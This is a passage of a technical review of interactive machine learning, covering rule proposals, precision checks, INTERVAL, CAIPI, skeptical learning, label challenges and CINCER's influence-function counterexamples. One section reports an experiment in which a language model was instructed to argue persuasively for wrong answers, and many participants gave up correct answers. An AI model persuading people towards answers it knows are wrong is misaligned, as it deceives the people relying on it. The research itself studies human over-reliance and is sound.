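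Finding a single cut-off takes about the same number of answers whether the system asks for labels or proposes rules. Binary search needed ten labels to find the cut-off among 1,000 applicants. If the system instead proposes the middle one of the remaining cut-offs each time, any counterexample rules out at least half of them, so nine proposals are always enough. But judging a proposal takes far more effort than labelling one applicant, because the expert has to be sure that all 1,000 decisions are right before accepting it.

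Proposals can save many more questions on other problems. Suppose the expert wants exactly one of the 1,000 applicants. Asking for labels may take 999 questions, and so may proposing "invite only this one" for each applicant, since every "no" eliminates only one possibility. If the system may propose "invite nobody", the expert has to reply with the one counterexample, which identifies the applicant. Angluin describes a general version of this strategy, in which the system proposes labelling each item as the majority of the remaining candidate rules would. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates. However, the majority's labels may not correspond to any rule that the system is allowed to propose, or to one that a person could read.

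For some families of rules, such as those that require several conditions to hold at once, the system can find the majority's labels without listing every candidate rule. Suppose the expert invites every applicant with enough experience, regardless of marks, and the system knows only whether each applicant has enough experience and whether they have high marks.

1. The system starts with every possible condition: experienced, inexperienced, high marks, low marks. Nobody can meet all four, so its first proposal is to invite nobody.
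2. The expert names an experienced applicant with low marks who deserves an invitation. The system deletes the two conditions that this applicant fails, "inexperienced" and "high marks", and proposes inviting experienced applicants with low marks.
3. The expert names an experienced applicant with high marks. The system deletes "low marks" and proposes inviting everyone with experience, which the expert accepts.

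Each counterexample removes at least one condition. Angluin shows that with $n$ yes-or-no attributes and conditions that each list at most $k$ alternatives, the system needs at most about $(2n+1)^k$ proposals. This is manageable when $k$ is small, but the method still relies on the expert never accepting a wrong rule.

Angluin writes that experts can reasonably classify individual cases, but that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers about whole rules. She therefore replaces the expert's verdict on a rule with a test. The system draws random items, the expert labels them, and the system treats the rule as correct if it agrees with every label. Some later theory simplifies the problem by making the opposite assumption. *Malicious Omissions and Errors* studies teachers who give faulty answers about single items, but assumes that their answers about whole rules are correct.

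### How many items it takes to check a rule

Suppose a proposed rule covers 400 applicants and labels 90% of them correctly, a share called its precision. If the expert approves the rule, that one decision produces 360 right labels and 40 wrong ones. But the expert doesn't know the rule's precision and may want evidence that it is higher than 90%.

The expert can label a random sample of the applicants whom the rule covers. If the rule is wrong for a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, the chance of finding no error among $q$ sampled applicants is $(1-\epsilon)^q$. For a rule with 90% precision, this chance is 5.2% after 28 applicants and 4.7% after 29. So finding no error among 29 applicants rules out a precision of 90% or less at the usual 5% level. The number of labels needed rises quickly as the required precision increases.

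| Precision to rule out | Sampled items needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 75% or less | 11 |
| 90% or less | 29 |
| 95% or less | 59 |
| 99% or less | 299 |

Labelling 29 applicants to gain 400 labels is still worthwhile, and the system can train on those 29 labels too. But the test often rejects good rules. A rule with 98% precision has only a 56% chance of making no errors on 29 applicants. An expert who accidentally mislabels 2% of applicants would reject a perfect rule 44% of the time. Allowing one error in a sample of 46 protects equally well against rules with a precision of 90% or less, and it raises the 98% rule's chance of passing to 77%.

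The sample contains only applicants whom the rule covers, so it can't show which applicants the rule should have covered but missed. The number of wrong labels may also understate the harm they do. An expert who labels 400 applicants and makes 40 careless mistakes will probably scatter them, and a model trained on the labels can partly average them out. A rule that declines everyone with little experience may make all 40 of its errors on career changers, in which case a model trained on its labels learns to decline career changers too.

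### INTERVAL: asking about items and rules together

INTERVAL combines the two kinds of question when training a text classifier. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, designed it for experts who have little time and who find it difficult to think up enough good rules unaided. It starts with 20 labelled texts per category and no rules, and repeats this cycle:

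1. The system trains a classifier on the labelled texts and on the labels that approved rules give to other texts.
2. It groups similar texts and picks one from a group in which the classifier's predictions are uncertain.
3. The expert labels that text.
4. The system searches for rules that would give this text the same label. Each rule must cover at least 100 unlabelled texts and be right for at least 75% of the labelled texts it covers.
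5. The expert accepts or rejects the most precise of these rules, usually just one per text.

The system handles ten texts before it retrains. One was a news report in which India's prime minister described the international environment as favourable for development. The simulated expert labelled it "World". The system then proposed a rule that every article containing "prime minister" belongs under "World", and a second rule that every article containing "international" does too. The expert accepted the first rule but rejected the second, because "international" also appears in business news.

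The rules can also use words that a language model predicts from the text. The system adds an unfinished sentence such as "Overall, the experience is …" to a restaurant review, and RoBERTa, a model from 2019, fills in the blank. A rule can then label the review negative if the model's most likely words include "terrible". This covers reviews that share no telling words, like one from a customer who has been three times and won't go back. Removing these rules lowered the average score by about three points.

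Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six public datasets covering spam, film reviews, restaurant reviews, question types and news topics. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the classifier finds. The figures are averages over ten runs on each of the six datasets.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
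| 20 labelled texts per category | 68.0 |
| The same, plus 100 more labels (best active learning method) | 76.1 |
| The same, plus rules written by experts | 76.8 |
| INTERVAL with 10 questions | 76.2 |
| INTERVAL with 100 questions, half about rules | 82.8 |
| All the training labels | 88.0 |

Ten questions to INTERVAL's expert improved the model as much as a hundred ordinary requests for labels. Questions about labels and questions about rules both helped, since asking only about rules with the same budget gave a lower score, 78.2. Asking about up to five rules per text did slightly worse than asking about one, because the extra rules tended to be redundant or less accurate and used up questions that could have gone to new texts.

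The researchers also examined which rules are worth having. For each of six datasets, they trained classifiers on more than 1,000 combinations of rule set and method, using existing rules written by experts. The rule set's precision predicted the classifier's score better than its coverage did on all six datasets, although for news topics the two were almost equally predictive. They advise concentrating on precision once the rules cover half of the texts.

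These experiments assume that answering a question about a rule takes the same effort as answering one about a text. Reading a rule and imagining its exceptions probably takes longer, so Karamanolakis and colleagues calculated how much effort a rule question could take before ordinary active learning performed equally well. The limit averaged 5.2 times the effort of labelling one text, and ranged from two times for classifying questions by type to nine times for restaurant reviews.

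The main weakness is that a simulated user answered all the questions instead of a person. It looked up the true label of every text that a rule covered and accepted the rule if its precision exceeded a set threshold. A real expert could get comparable information only by labelling a sample, and even ruling out a precision of 75% or less takes 11 labels, more than the limit for any of the six datasets. INTERVAL's advantage therefore depends on experts recognising bad rules from their knowledge of the subject. That seems realistic for "international", where an exception comes to mind at once. It seems less realistic for a condition on the words a language model supplies, because the expert has to guess how the model will complete the sentence for texts nobody has read.

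The models are also small by current standards, and Karamanolakis and colleagues expected larger ones to propose better rules. A current language model could label most of these reviews and messages directly, which weakens the case for using rules to get cheap labels. Rules are still useful when someone needs to know why an item got its label, or when running a large model on every item would cost too much.

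### Correcting the reason for a prediction

Many models cannot be written out as a readable rule, but a system can still show a person the main reasons for one prediction and ask them to correct those reasons. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) does this with a method called CAIPI, developed for cases where a model is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose the hiring software also receives the month in which each application arrived, and most of the applicants invited so far happened to apply in March. The model may then invite a strong applicant partly because of the month. Confirming the label "invite" would not reveal the problem and could make it worse.

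CAIPI picks an item the classifier is uncertain about, as in ordinary active learning, but also shows the person the predicted label and an explanation for it. The explanation comes from LIME, a method that works with any classifier. LIME makes many variants of the item by removing or changing parts of it, such as words in a document, and records how the classifier labels each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, giving more influence to variants close to the original. Only a few parts are allowed to have any weight in the sum, and these form the explanation.

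If the label is wrong, the person only has to correct it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person points it out. CAIPI then makes copies of the item, changing only the irrelevant part and keeping the label, and adds them to the training data. For example, it would copy the strong applicant with arrival months of June, September and January, and label each copy "invite". Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples, although they are invented items that keep the original label.

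The copies work because the month now varies while the label does not, so the month no longer helps to predict the label. Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w$, and two copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie exactly on the edge of its margin, the gap it tries to keep between the two labels. The copies then have the same score, so $w \cdot x_1 = w \cdot x_2$ and hence $w \cdot (x_1 - x_2) = 0$. Since they differ only in the month, the weight on the month must be zero. Copies further from the margin do not constrain the weights in this way, which is one reason to make several.

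Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They placed a grey patch in one corner of each picture. Its shade indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the original training pictures reached 98% accuracy on them and 48% on the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised patch raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. This is strong evidence that the copies can break a false association. But Teso and Kersting corrected every training picture in advance, whereas a person using an interactive system would correct only the few items it asked about.

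A second experiment used coloured grids that followed two rules at once, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every grid satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of labels could show which rule the person had in mind. Corrections moved a classifier towards whichever rule the simulated user chose, provided that the classifier favoured explanations with few parts. They had little effect on a similar classifier without that preference, because it could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules. In a third experiment, on messages from newsgroups about atheism and Christianity, corrections steadily improved how well the model's explanations matched a list of relevant words.

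In all three experiments, the corrections came from a program that identified every irrelevant part without error. In a separate questionnaire, 17 students watched a system learn but did not correct it. The researchers told them that a small black-and-white image was positive if its two top corners were white, then showed them three training sessions of five rounds each. The system made the same predictions in each session, wrong three times and then right twice, and only the explanations differed. The table shows how many students answered "yes" after each session.

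| Explanations shown | Learned to classify correctly? | Learned the correct rule? | Check ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Settled on the two top corners | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Never settled on the right corners | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Bad explanations had the clearest effect. Most students stopped believing in the system even though its last two answers were right. This was appropriate, because they knew the true rule and could see that the system was not using it. Good explanations had less effect, and only two more students than in the first session believed that the system classified correctly. The images had nine pixels and the rule involved two of them, so the study provides little information about whether people can spot an irrelevant reason in a long document or a medical scan.

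Explanations can also mislead the person answering. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), an earlier and longer version of the work, warns that a model trained on few labels gives arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw the person's attention to the wrong parts of an item. It recommends hiding the explanations for the first few rounds, but this delays corrections when the model probably needs them most.

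Other systems let people correct a model's reasons more directly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, which sorts email and shows users which words it relies on and how strongly. Users can raise or lower a word's importance, and in tests this helped them understand the system and adapt it more quickly. The paper also describes XGL, in which people respond to a summary of the model's rules with counterexamples, much as Angluin's teacher does, and tools that let people edit the rules. Some of these tools change the training data to match the edit, while others leave the model unchanged and apply the edited rule to its output. The second approach guarantees that the edit takes effect, but the underlying model keeps making the same mistake wherever the rule does not apply.

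## When should the system dispute a person's label, and do people then correct it?

A person who labels hundreds of items will get some wrong, and a system that trains on every answer will learn those mistakes. Asking each question several times catches careless slips but multiplies the work. Skeptical learning asks a second time only when the model gives reason to doubt a label. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (2019) for a phone app that asked students about their daily behaviour. Students are not trained annotators, and an app that questions them all day will collect a fair number of careless answers.

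### The score behind a challenge

Suppose the hiring expert declines an applicant whom the model would invite. To decide whether to challenge the label, the system combines the model's confidence in each label with a track record for each party, the share of that party's past labels that became the final label. Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, write the score as

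$$S = c_M\, r_M - c_P\, r_P.$$

Here $c_M$ is the model's confidence in its own label, and $c_P$ is its confidence in the person's label. $r_M$ and $r_P$ are the track records of the model and the person. The system challenges the person's label when the two labels differ and $S$ is above a threshold, which is 0 in the examples below.

If the model gives "invite" a confidence of 0.8 and "decline" 0.2, and the model's record is 0.7 and the expert's is 0.9, then $S = 0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.38$. The system challenges the label, even though the expert has the better record.

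At the start, the person's record is 1 and the model's is 0. The same confidences then give $S = 0.8 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 1 = -0.2$, so the system does not dispute the label, and it will not dispute any label, however confident the model is, until some of the model's predictions have matched the expert's labels. The records stand in for the uncertainty that more labels would remove, which few models output directly.

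Each party has a separate record for each label, because a model may be good at recognising clear invitations and poor at everything else. Mazzoni and colleagues describe a record as the share of a party's uses of a label that became final, but their formula divides by all past items instead of by those uses. This matters to anyone implementing the score because the formula, taken literally, would give a party a low record for a rare label even if the party had always used it correctly.

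In *Skeptical Learning*, Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022) have the system challenge a label when $c_M r_M$ exceeds the person's record multiplied by a fixed threshold, which they set at 0.2. This test ignores the model's confidence in the person's label. If the model gives "invite" 0.50, "waiting list" 0.45 and "decline" 0.05, the expert chooses "waiting list", and the records are again 0.7 and 0.9, the two tests disagree. The first score is $0.35 - 0.405$, which is below zero, so the system accepts the label. Under the second test, 0.35 exceeds $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so the system challenges the label even though the model gives "invite" and "waiting list" nearly equal probabilities.

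Their system also works in three stages. At first, it asks about every item and never objects. Once it would have contradicted the person often enough, it starts to challenge labels while still asking about every item. In the last stage, it asks only about items for which the model has low confidence. The labels form a hierarchy, so the system doesn't object when one answer is just less specific than the other. For example, if a student reports travelling by "vehicle" and the model predicts "bus", the system keeps "vehicle".

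When the system challenges a label, the person can keep it, adopt the model's label or choose a third. The system accepts this second answer as final, because the method assumes that people cooperate and that their mistakes come from inattention. In the original method, the challenge states the model's label but gives no evidence for it. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-Based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) introduced CINCER, which also shows the person an earlier example that conflicts with their answer. A later system called FRANK does the same.

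### A track record rewards people who never yield

The person always makes the final decision, so their record measures how often they kept their first answer, not how often they were right. Suppose two experts each label 100 applicants. The model agrees with 80 of each expert's labels, and the system disputes the other 20 and is right about ten of them. The first expert concedes the ten mistakes. The second made the same ten mistakes but concedes nothing, and so ends up with the better record.

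| | Expert's record | Model's record | Score of the next dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, who concedes ten mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second expert, who concedes none | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.01 |

The last column assumes confidences of 0.55 and 0.45 and, for simplicity, one record per party instead of one per label. The system would challenge the first expert again and leave the second alone. Experts who admit mistakes are therefore challenged more often than those who never do, and the second expert's ten wrong labels stay in the training data. Basing the record on a few items with independently checked labels would avoid this, but someone would have to check those labels.

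Mazzoni and colleagues propose a record in which old labels count for less than recent ones. This makes a model's early errors matter less over time and lets the system notice when a person becomes tired or careless. It doesn't help when a person is stubborn, because the record still counts whatever they insisted on as correct. In their design, called BRIDGET, the model may take over most of the labelling only once a minimum number of items have been labelled, the model's average record is high enough, and the person consents. But a model that has learned to repeat a stubborn expert's mistakes would have an excellent record. After the handover, BRIDGET calls the person back for items on which the model is unsure and for a random selection of the others. Mazzoni and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

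### Tests with a simulated user who always admits mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested skeptical learning on data from 72 students at the University of Trento. For a week, an app asked the students every half hour what they were doing, where they were and who was with them, and received 17,207 answers to 27,111 questionnaires. The researchers compared the answers about location and travel with reference labels, which they worked out from maps of university buildings, the place where each student spent most nights and, for the 32 students who agreed to share it, Google's data on their movements.

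The students' labels disagreed with the reference far more than the researchers had expected. Only 21.6% of the students had error rates of 10% or less, and 27% had rates of 25% or more.

The researchers ran the learning algorithm afterwards on the stored data, so a simulated user stood in for the students and gave the reference label whenever the system objected. Under that assumption, skeptical learning helped the least reliable students most. Their models' F1 scores were up to 0.20 higher than with a system that never objected, whereas the gain for the most reliable students was small. The share of labels the system challenged ranged from 13% for the most reliable group to 23% for the least reliable. Discarding the disputed items without asking anyone gave the worst models in every group.

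Much of the improvement came from recognising travel. The least reliable students tended to report being at home or at the university when the reference labels showed them travelling. Their models recognised 13% of those moments without challenges, 30% with skeptical learning and 96% when the system challenged every label. However, according to the reference labels, this group was travelling in half of the test items, compared with 9% for the most reliable group. Students are unlikely to spend half their time travelling, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels.

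Zhang's *Personal Context Recognition via Skeptical Learning* (2019), an earlier summary of this research, reports that F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.34. It also sorts users into four types. Skeptical learning helped substantially with inattentive and predictable users, made no difference for reliable users, and failed to learn with "tricksy" ones.

### What Gaussian processes repair

The original system's overconfident random forests not only missed new kinds of places but could also keep contradicting a person who had been right every time. The Gaussian-process version that Bontempelli and colleagues built in 2020 addresses both faults. When the two labels differ, the probability of a challenge is

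$$P(\text{challenge}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_M - \mu_P}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\mu_M$ and $\mu_P$ measure how strongly the labelled examples support the model's label and the person's label, and $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about the item. The function $\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability, so $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$.

For an applicant who resembles many labelled ones, the support might be 0.8 against 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The ratio is then 2, and the system almost certainly objects. For an applicant unlike any labelled before, the support might be 0.10 against 0.05 with an uncertainty of 1, which gives a 52% chance of an objection. That seems high for a model with almost no data on such applicants. The chance is this high because the model always predicts the label with the most support, so $\mu_M - \mu_P$ is never negative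 for a label already in its training data. The system therefore challenges at least half of such disagreements on average.

The system can only challenge a label that it has requested. A similar formula, $1 - \Phi(\mu_M/\sigma)$, gives the probability of a request, which is 0.4% for the familiar applicant and 46% for the unfamiliar one. So in practice, most challenges concern items for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

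This version has no separate stages, so the system can ask about a new category whenever one turns up. Nobody has to tune a threshold before knowing how the person behaves. The system also updates the existing model after each label, whereas the older system rebuilt its forest from scratch. It no longer uses the track records, so a stubborn expert doesn't get fewer challenges for being stubborn. The drawback is that the system doesn't directly measure how reliable a person is, so a careful expert's good history counts only through the labels that the model has learned from.

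Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two versions on artificial data with six categories, where a simulated user gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. The older version did about 5% better when only 10% of labels were wrong and the categories arrived in random order. In the other conditions, it either asked about almost everything or stopped asking too early. On the Trento data, the older version's score levelled off after about 70 rounds, while the new version was still improving at 200 and had issued only about 15 challenges.

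The simulated user in the artificial task was more realistic than the one Zhang and colleagues used, because it sometimes repeated a mistake when challenged. But it always kept a correct label, so in both sets of experiments a challenge could never turn a correct label into a wrong one.

### Four weeks of challenges in Trento

In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested the Gaussian-process version with real users, running it on students' phones for four weeks. In the first week, the app asked only for the student's location, every half hour, and accepted every answer. In the second and third weeks it kept asking, and at 7 p.m. it sent all the day's challenges together to avoid repeated interruptions. Each challenge gave a time and the model's label for it, and asked whether that label was correct. Students who answered "no" then gave their location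 for that time again. In the fourth week, the app stopped asking for labels and sent a daily list of the model's predictions, from which students picked out the wrong ones.

Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 sent at least some sensor data and answers. The number sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last, even though students could earn €30 by completing at least three quarters of the questions. The 42 who filled in a background questionnaire all came from the department of information engineering and computer science, and 90% were men.

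On most days, people left more than half of the challenges unanswered. Some phones were offline, and some people did not reply in the 12 hours before a question expired. When they did reply, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time. When they rejected it, they kept their first label 80% of the time. These figures imply three outcomes for every 100 answers:

- 25 adopted the model's label.
- 60 kept the person's first label.
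- 15 gave a third label, different from both.

People therefore changed their first answer about 40% of the time, but only 25 of every 40 changes were to the model's label. The rest were to a third label, and these are hard to interpret. The challenge may have led people to notice a real mistake even though the model's suggestion was also wrong, or they may have misremembered in the evening where they had been that morning.

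Challenging people's labels did not improve the model. Over the last two weeks, its F1 scores overlapped with those of a version that never challenged labels. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that participants were mostly consistent, perhaps because they answered only one kind of question for a short time, and that missing sensor data weakened the predictions. They also suggest that annoyed participants may have rejected the model's labels automatically.

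Another limitation is that the comparison used the participants' own labels as the correct answers. If somebody insisted on a wrong location, the calculation marked the model wrong for predicting the right one. The study therefore can't show how many of the accepted corrections were right, and it is only weak evidence about the labels' accuracy. It is good evidence that challenges did little to improve this model with these users.

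The last week's results were more encouraging. Participants rated an average of 76% of the predicted locations as correct, which suggests that the model could have answered many of the half-hourly questions for them. That figure may be too high, because people had to mark only the mistakes in a daily list of about 30 entries, and anyone who skimmed it would have approved errors by default.

### When a challenge does more harm than good

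Disputing labels makes them more accurate overall only if people correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the system disputes 100 labels, of which 25 are wrong. If people fix 20 of the wrong labels and make 8 of the 75 right ones wrong, the number of correct labels rises from 75 to 87. If they fix 20 and make 25 wrong, it falls to 70.

In general, if a share $w$ of the disputed labels is wrong, people fix a share $f$ of those, and they spoil a share $s$ of the right ones, then the net gain per disputed label is

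$$wf - (1-w)s.$$

If a quarter of the disputed labels are wrong ($w = 0.25$) and $f = 0.8$, the gain disappears once people spoil about 27% of the right labels. With the same $f$, that threshold rises to 80% if half of the disputed labels are wrong and falls to 9% if only a tenth are.

The share of disputed labels that are wrong depends on how the expert's error rate compares with the model's. Suppose there are two possible labels, the expert mislabels 10% of applicants, the model mislabels 24%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 applicants, they disagree on 292, and the expert is wrong on 76 of those, or 26%. If the expert's error rate were 25%, the figure would be 51%. This is one reason why skeptical learning helped the unreliable students most. When the annotator is careful and the model is mediocre, most disagreements come from the model's errors, so the system should dispute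 a label only when the model is most likely to be right.

Counting wrong labels probably understates the harm. When people replace a correct label with a wrong one, they usually adopt the model's, and the system then trains on it. Unlike a careless slip, this error reinforces a mistake the model already makes.

### How readily people give way to an AI

We need to know how often people abandon a correct answer because a machine disagrees with them. Experiments outside interactive machine learning have measured this directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The participants then answered five of the questions again after receiving advice from a language model, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer whether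 or not it was correct.

Their third experiment, with 420 psychology students, is the closest to a challenge. The last of the five questions was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation of up to five minutes with it, while others saw only a single line, "The correct answer is: …". After the one-line hint, 17% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% after the conversation.

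The assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them, which gave it a track record. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the last question.

| Assistant's earlier advice | Students learned the answers? | One-line hint | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 25% | 67% |
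| Always wrong | Yes | 6% | 21% |
| Always right | No | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong | No | 16% | 48% |

People became more careful with a bad adviser only when they could see that it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the differences in how they responded to good and bad advisers could have been due to chance. Annotators usually get no such feedback, because nobody has the correct labels yet, so they can't be expected to learn when to ignore a system's objections.

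The earlier questions in the same experiment allow a rough estimate of how many labels disputes would fix and how many they would spoil. Among students who received no feedback, one-line hints changed 25% of wrong answers to right ones and 32% of right answers to wrong ones. Conversations changed 81% of wrong answers to right ones and 48% of right answers to wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to 100 disputes, of which 25 were justified, hints would fix 6 labels and spoil 24, a net loss of 18. Conversations would fix 20 and spoil 36, a net loss of 16. To break even, the system would have to be right in about 56% of disputes with hints and 37% with conversations.

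These figures shouldn't be applied directly to labelling, because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and gave true and false advice to different groups of students. A student usually knows more about where they were that morning than about a physics puzzle, and a hiring expert knows more about applicants. The advice from Jones and colleagues' assistant was also meant to persuade, unlike a message that only reports a disagreement. But the estimate does show that a more convincing challenge isn't necessarily better, since it also needs to convince people more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

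Participants' confidence strongly affected whether the assistant persuaded them. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the last question was one participants had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 23%. The assistant persuaded them about 89% of the time, regardless of its history, and did so no more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This is a particular concern for active learning, which asks many questions about borderline items.

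In the fourth experiment, disputes corrected more answers than they spoiled. The adviser was either a language model or another participant, everyone learned the correct answers as they went along, and half of the disputed final answers were wrong. Accuracy on that final question rose from 50% to 61%. Participants accepted the language model's advice 78% of the time when it was true and 63% when it was false, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. Per 100 disputes, that is a net gain of about 8 correct answers with the language model and 16 with the less persuasive humans, although the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

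In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a system contradicts them once, without any debate. They asked 81 people, mostly under 35, to read eight descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each, and rate their confidence. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason, and the participants chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half contradicted it.

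People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The low second figure suggests that few of the changes came from having to answer twice. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference. The researchers did not treat any of the diagnoses as correct, so the experiment did not measure whether the changes were improvements.

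The confidence ratings suggest that labels spoiled by a challenge would be hard to find afterwards. Among people who kept their diagnosis, confidence in it fell by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A system that weighted labels by how sure annotators were after a challenge would therefore tend to give more weight to the labels they had changed.

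## Which earlier example should the system show when it disputes a label?

A challenge that asks only "Are you sure?" directs the person to the label they have just given, but the mistake may be in an earlier one. Suppose the expert wrongly declined applicant F, who has 2 years' experience and 90 marks. Because of that decision, the model leans towards declining applicant G, who has 3 years' experience and 80 marks. When the expert invites G, the system objects. The expert confirms the invitation and the dispute ends, but the wrong label for F stays in the training data, where it can cause more bad predictions and unjustified challenges.

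Earlier skeptical systems check a label only when it arrives, so they never return to a wrong label that gets past the check. Teso and colleagues identify this as a flaw. Asking annotators again about old labels seems to help even when the system picks items from the training set at random. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), doing so gave a better model than never asking again. CINCER, short for "contrastive and influent counter example strategy", instead looks for the old item that conflicts most with the new label and shows the person both examples.

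### How CINCER chooses a counterexample

CINCER first decides whether a new label is suspicious. Let $\tilde y$ be the person's label for item $x$ and $\hat y$ the label the model considers most probable. The margin is

$$\mu = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\tilde y \mid x),$$

which is zero when the two agree. If the margin is below a threshold, the system accepts the label and trains on it. Otherwise it searches the training data for a counterexample and shows the pair to the person, who can relabel either item, both or neither. The system then retrains on the result. The test uses no track records, so conceding mistakes doesn't bring an expert more challenges.

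For G, the averaging model's score is 0.44 for "invite" and so 0.56 for "decline". If we treat these scores as probabilities, the margin is 0.12, which counts as suspicious at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.2.

Teso and colleagues set three requirements for the counterexample:

- It should be contrastive, meaning that it helps to explain the suspicion. If the system removed it from the training data and retrained, the model would find the person's label more probable.
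- It should be influential. If its label turns out to be wrong, correcting it should improve the model as much as possible.
- It should be pertinent, so that the person can see why it counts against their label. CINCER therefore considers only earlier examples whose label matches the model's prediction.

The restriction on labels makes the pair easy to interpret. If the earlier label is right, the system is probably right to dispute the new one. If the new label is right, the earlier one is more likely to be wrong.

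In G's case the model predicts "decline", so the candidate examples are the three declined applicants. The averaging model is small enough to retrain three times, leaving out a different one of them each time.

| Applicant removed | G's score for "invite" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | |
| 1 year, 40 marks | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| 3 years, 20 marks | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| F (2 years, 90 marks) | 0.56 | **+0.12** |

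Only removing F makes "invite" more probable, so the system shows F. The expert can then see that inviting G fits badly with having declined F, and can correct F's label instead of insisting on G's label.

### Estimating what removal would do

With 1,000 labelled applicants and a neural network, the same comparison could take hundreds of retrainings for every dispute. CINCER estimates the results instead with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics. The estimate is

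$$\theta_{-k} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's current parameters, $\theta_{-k}$ for the parameters after retraining without example $k$, and $n$ for the number of training examples. The loss $\ell_k$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to example $k$'s label, so it is high when the model fits that example badly. Its gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this loss fastest. Training on the example limits how far the parameters move in that direction, so they move further that way when it is removed.

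How far the parameters move depends on the other examples. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The other examples hold the parameters in place where the loss curves sharply, but a single example can move them a long way where it is nearly flat.

The system also needs to know how that movement affects the disputed label. $\nabla P(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would make the person's label more probable. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products estimates the change in probability. CINCER selects the example with the largest value:

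$$k^* = \underset{k\,:\,y_k = \hat y}{\arg\max}\;\; \nabla P(\tilde y \mid x)^{\top} F^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k.$$

The condition under "arg max" limits the search to examples whose label $y_k$ equals the prediction $\hat y$. The formula drops the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every candidate, and replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$.

### Why CINCER uses the Fisher matrix

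The influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, where the loss rises in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that neural networks rarely meet this assumption, because developers stop training early and the loss has many dips and ridges. The Hessian may then contain directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards.

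Inverting such a matrix can ruin the estimate. If the gradient has size 1 in some direction, dividing by a curvature of 0.5 gives a step of 2, but dividing by 0.01 gives 100 and dividing by −0.01 gives −100. A tiny error in the measured curvature can therefore make an example that counts against the person's label look like strong support for it.

The Fisher matrix avoids the wrong sign. It is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_i)\, g_{iy}\, g_{iy}^{\top}, \qquad g_{iy} = \nabla \log P(y \mid x_i).$$

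The sums run over the training items and the possible labels. Under $F$, the curvature in any direction $v$ is an average of the squares $(g_{iy}^{\top} v)^2$, so it cannot be negative. It can still be zero or nearly zero, so researchers usually add a small constant to keep the matrix invertible. When the model's probabilities match the real ones, $F$ and the Hessian agree on average, so replacing the Hessian with $F$ keeps the curvature roughly right. Teso and colleagues reduce the computation further by considering only the parameters of the network's last layer.

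Later research has mostly supported this choice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats the Gauss–Newton matrix as standard practice and notes that it is identical to $F$ for the usual classification losses. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared Hessian approximations of different quality on a controlled classification task and found that the more accurate ones consistently gave better influence scores. This result was not guaranteed, because the influence formula is itself an approximation.

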